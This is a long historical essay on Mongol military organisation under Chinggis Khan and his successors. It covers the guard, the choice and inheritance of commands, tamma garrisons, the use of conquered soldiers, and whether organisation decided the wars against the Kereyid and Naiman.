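Charles Melville traced the *keshig* in the Mongol state in Iran, though some historians have thought that it survived only in China. He found that its recruits there came mainly from Iranian noble families, and Poghosyan adds Armenians and Georgians. Guards who had once taken turns at the door came to take part in lawmaking. At the end of the thirteenth century the Iranian ruler Ghazan gave the heads of the four shifts a seal each to stamp on the back of his edicts, so that none of them could later claim not to have known about an order.

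Historians disagree about how far this went. In the fourteenth century four leading commanders, the *ulus* emirs, governed alongside the khans of the Golden Horde. Atwood (2006), in *Ulus Emirs, Keshig Elders, Signatures, and Marriage Partners*, connects them with the elders of the guard. Uli Schamiloglu rejects this in *The Origin of the Ulus Emirs, Revisited* and argues that the emirs were the chiefs of the four leading tribes. The dispute resembles the one about whether the Barlas and the Jalayir were old tribes or former thousands.

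The guard could also divide the empire it was meant to hold together. Jones regards it as a key place where Mongols became loyal to a particular member of the ruling family, rather than as something they were loyal to in itself. This loyalty did not pass automatically to the next khan. When Möngke took the throne from Ögedei's descendants in 1251, he purged their supporters. Juvaini mentions a quiverbearer assigned to arrest Eljigidei, the commander Ögedei's son Güyük had sent to Iran. This Eljigidei may have been the same man Chinggis Khan's nightguards had once arrested for walking past them.

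A stronger case is El Temür, a Qipchaq officer who served for more than ten years in the guard of Prince Qaishan, later emperor until 1311. Qaishan's sons were passed over for the throne, but when the reigning emperor died in 1328, El Temür seized the capital and put one of them in power. He had selfish motives too, since he then ran the government himself, but his years in the guard explain which princes he chose and why people believed him.

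Guards could also turn on the ruler. *Seeking Loyalty*, a dissertation on Inner Asian guards from the sixth century to the fourteenth, compares the Yuan guard with several others, including that of the Abbasid caliphs in Iraq, one of whom was killed by his Turkish soldiers in 861. Guards helped kill an emperor in China in 1323. Tegshi, a senior official who feared punishment for corruption, also commanded a corps of Alans, a people from the Caucasus. Alan nobles had moved east with their soldiers after the Mongol conquest and served the great khans as guards. Tegshi posted his Alans outside the imperial camp at Nanpo while he and his fellow plotters killed the young emperor Shidebala in his tent. They also killed the chancellor, who was Antong's grandson and had inherited command of a guard shift at about eleven.

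## Were commanders chosen for ability?

Ability can have been only one of Chinggis Khan's reasons for choosing commanders. Several of his best generals came from families with no tradition of command, which suggests that he promoted some men on merit. But the commanders of 1206 also included his sons-in-law, his mother's foster sons and a man who had prophesied his success.

### Rising from below

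Jebe had the least claim on Temüjin's gratitude. He fought for the Tayichi'ud in 1201, and after their defeat he came to Temüjin and admitted shooting Temüjin's war horse from a ridge (§147). Temüjin said that a man who admitted this was worth having as a companion. Three years later Jebe rode in the vanguard against the Naiman. In 1211 he found the Juyong pass, north of what is now Beijing, strongly defended. He pretended to retreat until the Jin troops came out after him, then turned and destroyed them (§247).

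Sübe'etei belonged to the family of Jelme, whose father was a smith. When Temüjin first became khan, about 1189, Sübe'etei promised to gather and store goods for him (§124). The *Secret History* lists him as commander of a thousand by 1206. According to his biography in the *Yuan shi*, he began as a commander of a hundred, and in 1212 he was the first man into a Jin city that the Mongols stormed. If he was still leading a hundred in 1212, he rose by stages, and the *Secret History* has again dated a later rank to 1206.

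In 1220 Chinggis Khan sent these two men after the fleeing Khwarazm Shah. They rode on through the Caucasus and southern Russia, and returned towards the end of 1223. The historian Denis Sinor writes that they acted mostly on their own initiative. Their orders were to catch the Shah, make as many peoples as possible submit on the way, and rejoin the khan on a set timetable. Chinggis Khan could not send them new orders at such a distance, so he had to trust their judgement as well as their loyalty.

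Degei the shepherd and Güchügür the carpenter are weaker evidence for merit. They were brothers who had joined Temüjin by the time of his first election. Skrynnikova's *Chinggis Khan's distribution of posts to his comrades-in-arms* covers the jobs he assigned then, which put Degei in charge of the sheep and Güchügür in charge of the tent-carts. These were household posts, and by 1206 both men had been close to him for about seventeen years. Degei was also one of four men whom Chinggis Khan praised for never hiding what they saw or heard (§210), which sounds more like an informant's work than a general's.

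Skrynnikova counts 28 commanders of 1206 who had taken part in the first election, and asks whether such men were officials or courtiers. Some of them rose inside the household. Ögölei, a younger kinsman of Bo'orchu, carried a quiver about 1189, led the seventy dayguards in 1204 and commanded a thousand of them in 1206. Temüjin had also known his followers long enough to learn what they could do. He did not give Bedü'ün a thousand of his own in 1206, because he found him obstinate (§209). This was probably the same Bedü'ün who had joined him before the first election.

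### What Chinggis Khan thanked them for

In §§203–223 Chinggis Khan tells many of his commanders why he is rewarding them. He thanks some for years of loyalty and others for a particular service. He only occasionally picks a man for his skill at war. The table sorts the speeches by the main reason he gives.

| Main reason | Commanders |
|---|---|
| Loyalty over many years | Shigi Qutuqu (§203), Bo'orchu (§205), Qunan (§210), Jelme (§211), Önggür (§213) |
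| Loyalty to a former lord | Naya'a (§220) |
| A particular service | Mönglik (§204), Muqali (§206), Qorchi (§207), Jürchedei (§208), Boro'ul (§214), Sorqan Shira, Badai and Kishiliq (§219) |
| Death in his service, rewarded through their children | Quyildar (§217), Chaghan Gö'a (§218) |
| Skill in war | Qubilai of the Barlas (§209) |
| No clear reason | Jebe and Sübe'etei (§221), Degei (§222), Güchügür (§223) |

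The Qubilai in the table is not the later emperor. Chinggis Khan praised him for crushing strong opponents and put him in charge of military affairs in general.

The khan could promote a man out of both gratitude and respect for his skill. Jürchedei's service, for example, included leading an attack at Qalaqaljit Elet and wounding Toghril's son with an arrow. The speeches are also an unreliable guide to Chinggis Khan's motives, because a ruler sharing out honours in front of an assembly talks about what he owes people and has no reason to mention the candidates he turned down. Muqali was probably his ablest general, yet in §206 the khan explains Muqali's promotion by a sign from heaven that Muqali had once reported.

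Qorchi had also brought a message from heaven, and he turned out to be a much worse choice. He had asked for thirty wives, and in 1206 Chinggis Khan let him choose them from the peoples who had submitted (§207). When Qorchi went to collect them from the Tumad, they rebelled and took him prisoner (§241). Boro'ul died in this revolt. After the Mongols put it down, Chinggis Khan let Qorchi have his thirty Tumad women.

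A collection of sayings in Rashid al-Din gives better evidence that Chinggis Khan thought about skill. In one, Chinggis Khan calls a warrior of unmatched endurance unfit to command because the man never felt hunger or thirst and so would not notice when his soldiers did. In another, he says he will punish any commander of ten who cannot keep his squad in order and choose a replacement from the same ten. Rashid al-Din wrote more than seventy years after Chinggis Khan's death, and people often credit founders with wise sayings. But the remark about endurance is unusual enough that it may be genuine.

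The saying about commanders of ten matters because most officers were of low rank. Ninety-five units of a thousand needed about 950 commanders of a hundred and 9,500 commanders of ten, and the chronicles hardly mention how these men got their posts. Fan (2021) notes in *The Mongol Empire* that, according to Rashid al-Din, a few especially distinguished commanders of thousands were allowed to appoint their own officers, and infers that the others were not. If so, someone above them chose the officers, but Chinggis Khan can hardly have filled more than ten thousand posts himself.

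### When a commander failed

Shigi Qutuqu's defeat at Parwan in 1221 was the worst the Mongols suffered in the war against the Khwarazm Shah. According to Rashid al-Din, Chinggis Khan said calmly that Shigi Qutuqu had been used to winning and would be more careful now. When the army later passed the battlefield, he asked where the troops had stood and criticised the choice of ground. Shigi Qutuqu kept his standing and later became chief judge.

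Chinggis Khan was much angrier with Toquchar, whom the *Secret History* blames for the events that led to Parwan (§257). He had sent Jebe, Sübe'etei and Toquchar ahead, one behind another, with orders to go round the enemy's towns without touching them. Jebe and Sübe'etei obeyed, but Toquchar plundered land belonging to a local ruler, Khan Melik. Khan Melik then joined the Shah's son, Jalal al-Din, who beat Shigi Qutuqu. Chinggis Khan talked of executing Toquchar but in the end severely reprimanded him and took away his command. In Juvaini's account, a commander of the same name, a son-in-law of the khan, died attacking Nishapur in 1220. If both writers mean the same man, the punishment in §257 cannot have happened.

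The two cases suggest that Chinggis Khan forgave a general for losing a battle more readily than for disobeying an order. That would be a sensible rule for an army that wanted its generals to take risks. But Shigi Qutuqu had a special status. He had grown up in the khan's family, and in 1206 Chinggis Khan had promised not to punish him for up to nine crimes. Bo'orchu, Jelme, Boro'ul and Sorqan Shira received the same promise. These promises rewarded past conduct and went to men the khan already trusted, while the soldiers in a ten received nothing similar.

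When Chinggis Khan doubted a man, he could make him share a command. In §209 he told Qubilai of the Barlas to lead a thousand jointly with the obstinate Bedü'ün and to consult him, after which they would see how Bedü'ün behaved. This let the khan honour Bedü'ün, an early supporter, without giving him sole command of a regiment.

Güchügür also had a partner, Mulqalqu (§223), but nothing suggests that the khan distrusted Güchügür. Mulqalqu came from Jamuqa's people, the Jadaran, and had looked after Temüjin's horses since about 1189. Chinggis Khan may have thought that Güchügür, a carpenter, needed help commanding cavalry, or he may have had two old servants to reward and only enough households to form one thousand.

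### Sons-in-law

Men with the title *güregen* led at least 15 of the ninety-five thousands. Alchi, Butu and Alaqush, who kept their own peoples, led ten of these, and Olar, Buqa, Ashiq, Qadai and Chigü led one each. These eight men were 9 per cent of the 88 names on the list but led almost 16 per cent of the thousands. A few other commanders were close to the family without the title. For example, Chinggis Khan rewarded Jürchedei by giving him one of his wives, a niece of Toghril (§208).

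*Reconsidering the Chinggisids' Sons-in-Laws* (Landa, 2019) argues that the family's marriages, which eventually linked it to rulers as far away as the Caucasus, were a carefully considered policy. Landa treats the sons-in-law as an institution with its own place in the Mongol hierarchy, beside the companions and the guard, and has since written a book about them, *Marriage and Power in Mongol Eurasia* (2023). Anne Broadbridge places the family's relatives by marriage between the guard and the reorganised army. The most prominent vassal rulers among them commanded 2,000 to 5,000 men, when the normal unit was a thousand.

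Many of the commanders who were Chinggis Khan's sons-in-law probably had power before they married, since a chief with three thousand riders was a useful man to have in the family. Alaqush already ruled the Önggüt in 1204, and the *Secret History* places the marriage of a Mongol princess into his people after the quriltai (§239). His title of son-in-law on the list of 1206 may therefore be another later addition. Fan cites a passage in the *Yuan shi* in which Alchi receives the right to command his own people in 1227, as a reward for his part in Chinggis Khan's campaigns. This may have confirmed a position he already held, since the *Secret History* has him leading three thousand Onggirad in 1206.

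Marriage helped such families keep their commands. Jones, in *The curious case of the iniquitous in-laws*, cites Rashid al-Din's report that the descendants of Dai Noyan, an Onggirad chief, sat above the sons of the imperial family. He also cites Atwood's finding that princesses and their Onggirad husbands ruled the Xining area, in the west of the Yuan empire, until Mongol rule there ended. Atwood traces these Onggirad to Chigü, who led a single unit of a thousand in 1206.

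Chinggis Khan's sons and brothers, by contrast, are not on the list. He gave them shares of the people (§242) and chose commanders to go with them (§243). *Simply Chinggis* calls the empire "very much a family-run business", but adds that he did not fully trust his relatives and set up checks on them. His distrust gave him a reason to promote men of humble birth whatever their talents, because a smith's son had no followers who could make him khan. The four foundlings Chinggis Khan's mother brought up, Shigi Qutuqu, Boro'ul, Güchü and Kököchü, all led thousands, and none had relatives powerful enough to back him against the khan. Some of these men were very able, but the khan would have had good reason to prefer them to an equally able prince.

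### How quickly the ranks closed

The army of 1206 was open to people of almost any birth, provided that Chinggis Khan already knew them or needed them. Skrynnikova's 28 early supporters and the eight sons-in-law make up at most 36 of the 88 named commanders. The *Secret History* includes stories about Muqali, Jebe, Naya'a and about a dozen others, but it records little more than the names of most of the rest, so nobody can say what share of the commanders rose through talent.

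The posts began to close to outsiders as soon as Chinggis Khan handed them out. In several of the speeches he extends the reward "to the offspring of your offspring", and he gave the leading places in the guard to relatives of the same commanders. When Muqali died in 1223, his son Bol took over his title and his command in north China. Bol died five years later, and his son Tas succeeded him at about eighteen. Muqali had begun as a servant, but within about thirty years his grandson had inherited one of the highest positions in the empire.

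The Yuan court later tried to limit the inheritance of commands. According to the *Yuan shi*, the heirs of a commander of a hundred who died of old age did not at first inherit his post, nor did the heirs of a commander of ten thousand who had moved to another office. These restrictions soon lapsed, as did the rule about deaths from illness.

The khans still had some freedom of choice when they created new armies. Baiju, who succeeded Chormaqan as commander in the Caucasus, was not his son. Inheritance also produced some good generals. Sübe'etei's son Uriyangqadai fought in the conquest of Yunnan in the 1250s, and his grandson Aju was one of the commanders who besieged Xiangyang, the fortress that guarded the Song empire, from 1268 to 1273. Growing up in a general's household was probably the best military education available. But an equally gifted boy in one of their regiments could not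 have become its commander unless the family lost the post.

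## Could the system absorb conquered soldiers?

From 1211 the Mongols mostly fought far from home, against states with many more people than Mongolia. They needed to garrison distant frontiers and use the soldiers they had beaten. The decimal system helped with both. The khan could raise a new force by taking the same number of men from every unit of ten, and could make a surrendered general commander of a thousand without teaching the general's troops to fight like Mongols.

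### Two men from every ten

A garrison raised from several units was a *tamma*, and its soldiers were *tammachi*. The word's origin is uncertain, and scholars have derived it from Chinese for a scout's horse, Tibetan for a borderland and a Mongolian verb meaning "to govern". Rashid al-Din explains that the khan detached these troops from their thousands and hundreds and sent them to live in a province. Each thousand contributed a share of its men, who formed new units under a commander the khan appointed. They took their families and herds because they might never come back, and they needed a frontier with enough pasture.

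A man in a *tamma* lost the neighbours and hereditary officers he had grown up with. The ban on soldiers changing units did not protect those ties, because the khan could still transfer men himself.

### Muqali's army in north China

When Chinggis Khan turned towards Central Asia, he left the war against the Jin to Muqali, who set out in 1217 with 23,000 horsemen from the left wing. Apart from the Önggüt, most came from five peoples, the Jalayir, Onggirad, Ikires, Uru'ud and Mangqud, but one unit of a thousand was mixed. Fan identifies this unit with a force that Rashid al-Din calls the Qoshaqul. According to Rashid al-Din, the name means that two men out of every ten had gone to it.

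Rashid al-Din gives the Qoshaqul 3,000 men, who at that rate must have come from units totalling 15,000. The thousand in the campaign lists would have needed only 5,000. In an encyclopedia entry on the *tamma*, Paul Buell, a historian of Mongol China, also puts the force at perhaps a thousand in 1217–18. It may have grown later. Its men camped in very small groups ahead of the main army, "like stars in the sky", as one Chinese writer put it. Buell thinks their job was to raise the alarm and then get away, while the main army stayed on the grasslands of what is now Inner Mongolia until there was serious fighting to do.

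Historians use the word *tamma* for different parts of this army. Buell applies it to the main force and calls the scattered scouts *alginchi*, although Chinese writers called the scouts *tammachi*. Fan says the *tamma* was drawn from the five peoples, and argues that it broke up old tribal unions and created new social ties. This description fits the mixed thousand, but the Uru'ud and the Onggirad rode to China as contingents under their own chiefs. In Muqali's army, the Mongols mixed men from different peoples in a small advance force and kept most of the other soldiers in their existing groups.

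The later khans gradually took these troops away from Muqali's family. Qubilai set up an office for the *tammachi* of the five peoples in 1262, disbanded them in 1279, called them up again in 1282 and put them under the crown prince in 1284. They still remained a recognisable group. Buell notes that they kept plenty of horses when other Mongols in China ran short, and that some of their descendants ended up in the Ming armies.

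### Chormaqan's army in Iran and the Caucasus

In 1229 Ögedei sent Chormaqan, the former quiverbearer, to destroy Jalal al-Din, the son of the Khwarazm Shah. Jalal al-Din died in 1231 after fleeing the Mongols. Chormaqan moved on to the pastures of Azerbaijan and from there conquered Armenia and Georgia.

Juvaini says Chormaqan had 30,000 men, while Juzjani, a historian writing in Delhi, says about 50,000. Rashid al-Din gives 30,000 in one place and 40,000 in another. A Georgian chronicler names four leading commanders, Chormaqan, Cha'adai, Yisa'ur and Baiju. The figure of 40,000 could therefore be the nominal strength of four units of ten thousand, and 30,000 could be a better estimate of how many men they had.

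The army in Iran was more mixed than Muqali's cavalry. Rashid al-Din mentions, besides Mongols, a commander of Uighurs and another, Malikshah, who led Uighurs, Qarluqs, Turkmens and people from the oasis towns of Kashgar and Kucha. Juzjani adds nobles from Turkestan and captives from Khorasan. So within ten years of conquering Central Asia the Mongols were using its soldiers to conquer Iran. The senior officers, by contrast, came from families the khan knew well. Baiju was a relative of Jebe, and Cha'adai (not Chinggis Khan's son of that name) was a relative of Bo'orchu.

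The Armenian historian Kirakos Gandzakets'i describes how Baiju, who took over the army about 1242, managed this mixed army in battle against the Seljuk Turks of Anatolia. He put his bravest commanders among the foreign troops of various nations to prevent those troops from betraying him. Baiju evidently did not expect that serving in the army would be enough to make them loyal.

After the conquest, Ögedei ordered Chormaqan to stay where he was as commander of the *tamma* and to send him gold, brocades, pearls, horses, camels and mules every year (§274). The decree did not say how to get them. Grigor of Akner, an Armenian monk, writes that Chormaqan wanted the country cultivated and at peace, while two fellow commanders wanted to go on destroying it, and that the two died that same night. The story sounds like a miracle tale, but the quarrel itself was probably real. Kitagawa (1996), in a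 Japanese study of Chormaqan's army, points to a scribe's note in an Armenian manuscript copied in 1248, which also records a dispute between Chormaqan and two colleagues over how to treat the conquered land.

### Soldiers or governors?

Historians disagree about what a *tamma* was supposed to do after the fighting stopped. Ostrowski (1998), in *The tamma and the dual-administrative structure of the Mongol empire*, starts from another sentence in §274, which describes how Ögedei governed the Qipchaqs and the Rus' after conquering them in 1237–40. He placed both *darughachi* (governors) and *tammachi* over the peoples there, whose cities included Bulghar on the Volga and Kiev. Ostrowski interprets such pairs as a regular system of separate military and civil administrations. Fan finds his argument unconvincing because it depends heavily on the origins of words.

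Poghosyan, in *The System of Tamma in the Caucasus (According to Armenian Sources)*, lists the wider duties Buell assigns to the *tamma*: military supervision, civil government, collecting taxes, preventing revolts and extending the frontier. In this view, a *darughachi* later replaced the garrison, which moved on. May places the *tamma* within what he calls a "tsunami strategy", in which the Mongols devastated a wide area, withdrew from most of it, and left a *tamma* on the strip they meant to keep. From there it could raid and frighten the neighbours until the Mongols were ready to take the next strip.

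Events in Iran fit a gradual takeover by civil officials. In the same encyclopedia as Buell, May describes how Chin Temür, the governor of Khwarazm, pacified Khorasan after a revolt there. Chormaqan's lieutenants told Chin Temür to leave, and Chormaqan ordered him to come west. He appealed to Ögedei, who confirmed him as governor in 1232–33. Körgüz, a Uighur who had been Chin Temür's chamberlain, later obtained the right to tax the lands Chormaqan had conquered. Juvaini, the main source, writes that the generals treated the country as their own property. But his father was a finance official in Khorasan, so he was hardly neutral between generals and tax collectors.

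Iran also had civil officials from early on. Ögedei ordered four overseers to join the campaign, one each for himself, Batu, Cha'adai and Tolui's widow, presumably so that every branch of the family got its share. Ostrowski is therefore right that civil and military officials worked side by side. But the decree that made Chormaqan commander of the *tamma* also made him responsible for tribute. Ögedei seems to have separated military from civil power only during the 1230s, which reduced the generals' authority.

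### Decimal ranks for other peoples

Most conquered soldiers never joined a *tamma*. According to May, in *Military Integration in Mongol Warfare*, the Mongols organised soldiers who were not nomads by tens but let them stay together and fight as before, rather than trying to fit them into Mongol units.

Muqali had three such armies in addition to his 23,000 horsemen. Yelü Tuhua, one of the Kitans who had sworn the Baljuna oath, led one made up mostly of Chinese, and Uyar led another of Kitans. Jalar led the third, made up of the *juyin*, frontier troops of several peoples who had served the Jin around their capital and then changed sides. By the time Muqali died in 1223, he had far more Chinese than Mongol soldiers.

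Many of the Chinese soldiers came with a local strongman who had held a town or district while Jin rule collapsed. The Mongols gave him a decimal title and let him keep his men. In the 1230s Ögedei gave three such generals, the Chinese Shi Tianze and Liu Heima and the Kitan Xiao Chala, command of a "ten thousand" each. Together they had 36 units of a thousand, an average of twelve per general. The Mongols also counted the population and conscripted some 95,000 Chinese for a new infantry force. By 1241 about one in seven households in north China was a military household, which had to supply a soldier.

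Kitan and Jurchen horsemen and Chinese infantry gave the Mongols skills they lacked. Hüle'ü took a thousand Chinese catapult specialists to Iran in the 1250s. He also brought the Makrin, mountaineers from the Tianshan range, to deal with castles on cliffs. The Makrin were still a separate unit in northern Iraq more than a century later.

### Counting the settled population

The Mongols also extended the decimal system to civilians. Shigi Qutuqu and Yelü Chucai, a Kitan adviser to Ögedei, counted the households of north China in 1235–36. Yelü Chucai wanted to show the khan that taxing farmers would bring in more than plundering them. In the 1250s, Möngke's officials counted the people of China again, as well as those of Iran, the Caucasus and the Rus' lands. The American historian Thomas Allsen, who compared these counts, treated them as a single policy that gave the khan taxes and recruits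 from every part of the empire.

A Russian chronicler records under 1257 that Mongol census-takers went through the lands of Suzdal, Riazan and Murom and appointed commanders of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. They did not count the clergy. The people of Novgorod resisted, and in 1259 their own prince, Alexander Nevsky, made them accept the census.

These "thousands" and "ten thousands" kept the decimal numbering of the 1206 army but little of its way of life. Poghosyan cites Buell's definition of the later *tümen* as a district that could provide ten thousand soldiers, so the number was how many the khan might demand. A Russian farmer in a "ten" went on living in his village under his own prince. He did not move camp on a commander's orders, and he and the neighbours in his ten shared a tax bill.

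### Captives in tens

Besieging armies also included many prisoners, whom Persian writers call the *hashar*, or levy. In 1220 the Mongols besieged Khojend, in what is now Tajikistan, where the garrison held out on an island in the river. Juvaini counts 20,000 Mongols at the siege and 50,000 conscripts from conquered towns. The Mongols sorted the conscripts into tens and hundreds, set Mongol officers over them, and made them carry stones from a mountain about eighteen kilometres away to dam the river.

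At Samarkand, according to the historian Ibn al-Athir, the Mongols gave every ten prisoners a banner so that the defenders would take them for soldiers. Elsewhere they drove prisoners towards the walls ahead of their own troops, so the defenders had to shoot their countrymen first.

A prisoner could therefore be placed in a ten without becoming a member of the army. He had no share in the plunder and no prospect of promotion, and no commander answered to the khan for his survival. When the siege ended, the Mongols might kill him, send him home or take him to the next siege.

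Trained horsemen from the steppe did not always receive better treatment. Much of Samarkand's garrison was Turkish, and Ibn al-Athir writes that these soldiers surrendered because they thought the Mongols were of the same race and would spare them. The Mongols took their weapons and horses and then killed them, more than 30,000 men by Juvaini's count. Chinggis Khan may have had them killed because he could not spread that many armed strangers through his army in the middle of a war.

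### Loyalty or obedience?

Shi Tianze and Wu Xian both surrendered to Muqali's army, but only Shi Tianze stayed loyal. Wu Xian, a former Jin commander, became deputy to Shi Tianze's elder brother, Shi Tianni, who governed the city of Zhending in north China for the Mongols. In 1225 Wu Xian murdered Shi Tianni and went back to the Jin. Shi Tianze drove Wu Xian out, took over his brother's army and served the Mongols until his death fifty years later. In 1262 he helped to crush Li Tan's revolt. Qubilai now distrusted all the Chinese military families, and Shi Tianze suggested that none of them should hold both civil and military power. Seventeen of Shi Tianze's relatives are supposed to have given up their commands on a single day.

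Shi Tianze had done very well under the Mongols, so we cannot easily tell his loyalty from self-interest. But he kept serving them even when it hurt his family, which is the best evidence we have of his loyalty. The soldiers in his units had less to gain. After Qubilai died in 1294, desertion from the Chinese units became a serious problem.

In Georgia the Mongols made leading nobles commanders of ten thousand and had them send men, year after year, to fight at Alamut, a mountain fortress in Iran. According to the Georgian chronicler, the nobles met about 1246 to plan a revolt. The Mongols arrested them, tied them up naked in the sun and smeared them with honey, but the nobles all insisted that they had met to talk about taxes. Tsotne Dadiani, a noble who had escaped arrest, came voluntarily and sat down bound beside them. The Mongols decided that men like this were telling the truth and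 let them go.

Georgian troops fought bravely for the Mongols against the Seljuks in 1243, at Baghdad in 1258 and in Syria in 1260, but their lords rebelled against the khan in the same years. The decimal ranks had given the Georgian nobles a place in the Mongol army but no reason to prefer Mongol rule, and the soldiers followed their nobles.

The Mongol garrisons were not reliably loyal either. Michael Hope argues that Chormaqan's *tamma* (garrison army) owed its loyalty to the great khan, but that the long gaps between khans in the 1240s forced it to turn to princes nearer by. Baiju seems to have chosen Batu. A Christian historian in Egypt writes that Baiju asked Batu's advice in everything. When Hüle'ü arrived in 1256, he wanted the winter pasture on the Mughan plain, west of the Caspian, and ordered the old garrison to find grazing in Anatolia. He later executed Baiju, who had boasted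 of conquering Anatolia, and gave the command to Chormaqan's son. The Encyclopaedia Iranica article on Baiju suggests that his death was connected with the war that broke out in the early 1260s between Hüle'ü and Batu's brother Berke.

Jones (2021), in *The Objects of Loyalty in the Early Mongol Empire*, describes how loyalties to different people, families and institutions held the empire together when they aligned and weakened it when they conflicted. Baiju's army is a good example, because it had been loyal to the ruling family before the family split.

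### The Qara'unas

The garrisons on the border between Iran and India became peoples of their own. According to the Persian historian Vassaf, Chinggis Khan had each of his four sons send a thousand men there. Ögedei sent more men under commanders who belonged to Batu, Cha'adai and himself, but apparently none who belonged to Tolui's family. These troops had no single leader. When a local ruler complained about their raids in 1247, both sides took the case to the head of Cha'adai's house rather than to the great khan.

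Tolui's son Möngke put the general Sali in charge of the whole frontier and told him to obey Hüle'ü. After Möngke died in 1259, the arrangement broke down. Cha'adai's grandson Alghu sent an agent who won over Sali's officers and captured him. In 1262 Negüder, a commander from Batu's side, took in troops who had fled from Hüle'ü, and together they seized the country between Ghazna and the Indian border.

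The French historian Jean Aubin traced the people known as Qara'unas to these garrisons. Marco Polo, who says he barely escaped from them, says the name means people of mixed blood, with Indian mothers and Mongol fathers. Other writers call some of them Negüderi, after their old commander. In 1346–47 a Qara'unas chief, Qazaghan, killed the khan of the western half of Cha'adai's lands and ruled there through puppets. His forebears were probably garrison soldiers whom several princes had drawn from several units of a thousand about a century earlier.

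They had no common ancestor, and they had lost the officers who first commanded them. But they shared a territory that they had to defend against several khans at once, and they had wives from the surrounding country. They could also live by raiding India, so no prince could starve them into obedience. Chormaqan's army had been together for nearly as long, but Hüle'ü took its pastures and its commander, and no people came to be named after it. The comparison suggests that soldiers who served together became a new group only if they also kept their land and were left alone for a generation or two.

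The same thing happened to some conquered soldiers. The great khan's Alan guards retreated to Mongolia with the court when the Ming took Beijing in 1368. In the fifteenth century the Asud, whose name is the Mongolian plural for Alans, were one of the peoples of Mongolia. One of their chiefs, Arughtai, was for a time the most powerful man on the steppe. In Afghanistan, the name of the Hazara people probably comes from *hazara*, the Persian word for a Mongol regiment of a thousand, though how many of their ancestors were Mongol soldiers is disputed.

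## Did organisation win wars that better weapons did not?

Most of Chinggis Khan's soldiers fought with bows, axes and clubs, and so did the steppe peoples he beat first. Better weapons cannot explain his early victories, so writers on the Mongols have often credited the way he organised his army. The wars of 1203–04 come closest to a fair test of this claim, because the Mongols, the Kereyid and the Naiman had the same kinds of bows, ponies and herds. Organisation was one of the few things that could differ much between them.

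### The Kereyid, then the Naiman

Temüjin lost to the Kereyid at Qalaqaljit Elet in the spring of 1203 and beat them that autumn. He had not yet sorted his whole army into thousands, so that reform cannot have won him the victory. In the *Secret History*, he won by a trick (§§183–185). Two messengers told Toghril, the Kereyid ruler, that Temüjin's brother Qasar had lost track of Temüjin and wanted to submit. This was believable because Toghril was holding Qasar's wife and sons. Toghril agreed, and the messengers reported back that he was feasting in his golden tent. Temüjin's army rode through the night and surrounded him. Temüjin's orders of 1202 against looting may have helped, but they were already in force when he lost in the spring.

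Temüjin counted his army and formed the new units in the spring of 1204. By the *Secret History*'s dates he set out against the Naiman in the middle of May, so the commanders had at most a few months with their men. The horses were still thin from the winter, and Naiman scouts who caught one with a poor saddle concluded that the Mongols' horses were lean (§193). Temüjin halted to let the animals feed. At Dodai's suggestion his men lit decoy fires, and the scouts reported more fires than stars.

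Tayang Khan of the Naiman wanted to fall back over the Altai, draw the Mongols after him until their horses were exhausted, and then turn on them (§194). The plan was sensible, and much like what Mongol armies later did to others. His son Küchlüg said he was talking like a woman, and one of Tayang's generals reminded him that his father had never shown an enemy his back. Tayang lost his temper and advanced to meet the Mongols near the Orkhon river.

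Tayang's army ended up on a height called Naqu. Jamuqa, who had joined the Naiman, stood beside him and described Temüjin's commanders as dogs fed on human flesh, and Tayang kept moving farther up the mountain (§195). Jamuqa then left and sent Temüjin word that Tayang was too frightened to fight. That night the Naiman tried to slip away, and many fell from the cliffs. The Mongols finished off Tayang the next day (§196).

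The fires, the quarrel that pushed Tayang into battle, and the loss of Jamuqa's men could have decided the campaign even without the decimal system. The Naiman were also already divided before the campaign. Tayang's brother Buyuruq ruled part of the people separately and did not come to his aid.

But this story comes from the winners, and nobody on the Mongol side can have heard what Jamuqa and Tayang said to each other on the mountain. The *Yuan shi*, which follows the drier court chronicle, says the two armies fought until late afternoon. It also says that Jamuqa saw how orderly Temüjin's army looked, told his companions that it was no longer the army the Naiman had expected, and led his men away. This is the most direct evidence that organisation affected the result, although Chinese historians praised the good order of many victorious armies.

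The *Secret History* contains a similar hint. Temüjin told his men to march like a thicket of caragana (a thorny steppe bush), to draw up like a lake and to fight like a chisel (§195). Historians usually take this to mean that they should advance in scattered groups, spread out around the enemy and then strike hard at one point. An army would need units that knew their places to do all that in one day. But the meaning of the terms is a guess. Temüjin also put his brother Qasar in charge of the centre and his brother Otchigin in charge of the spare horses, so family still counted for a lot in the decimal army's first battle.

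The aftermath of these wars is better evidence for organisation than the battles. Toghril won in the spring of 1203, and within months his allies were plotting against him. Temüjin's army stayed together after 1204, apart from the Merkit revolt, and two years later he could assign ninety-five units of a thousand to commanders. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because Toghril's allies could hope to do better under somebody else, while by 1206 a discontented chief on the plateau had no rival khan left to join.

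### The Jin had tens and hundreds too

The Jin dynasty's losses to Chinggis Khan suggest that decimal units were not enough to win wars. Its Jurchen troops had served in units of a thousand and a hundred for about a century when he attacked in 1211, and the dynasty lost its capital four years later.

The units may have decayed by then, as Chen Gui complained, but he was writing about 1216, after five years of disastrous war, so defeat had caused some of the decay he saw. They had been at full strength in the census of 1183, and we know much less about their state in 1211. If decay explains their defeat, dividing men into tens and hundreds does little by itself, and the credit belongs to whatever made men turn up and obey. We would then need to judge organisation by something other than the result, or every army that lost would count as badly organised.

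The Jin force of foreign deserters and escaped captives offers some evidence on this question. According to the dynasty's official history, these men were known for being unruly, but their commander, Wanyan Chenheshang, trained them until they advanced and halted exactly as ordered. In 1228 he led four hundred of them against eight thousand Mongols at Dachangyuan, in north-west China, and won. The history calls it the first such victory in twenty years of war. The numbers are probably exaggerated, but a small force of strangers, with high pay and a good commander, had evidently learned to beat the Mongols without common pasture or hereditary officers to hold it together. The victory did not save the dynasty, which fell in 1234.

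### Ayn Jalut and the wars for Syria

The Mamluks of Egypt made soldiers loyal in almost the opposite way to Chinggis Khan. A soldier in one of Chinggis's thousands stayed among his family, and command of the unit passed from father to son. A Mamluk sultan or officer (*amir*) bought boys, mostly Qipchaq Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained in barracks far from their relatives. He freed them when they were grown, and they owed their loyalty to him and to the men they had trained with. Their sons did not normally become mamluks, so each generation of commanders came from new recruits.

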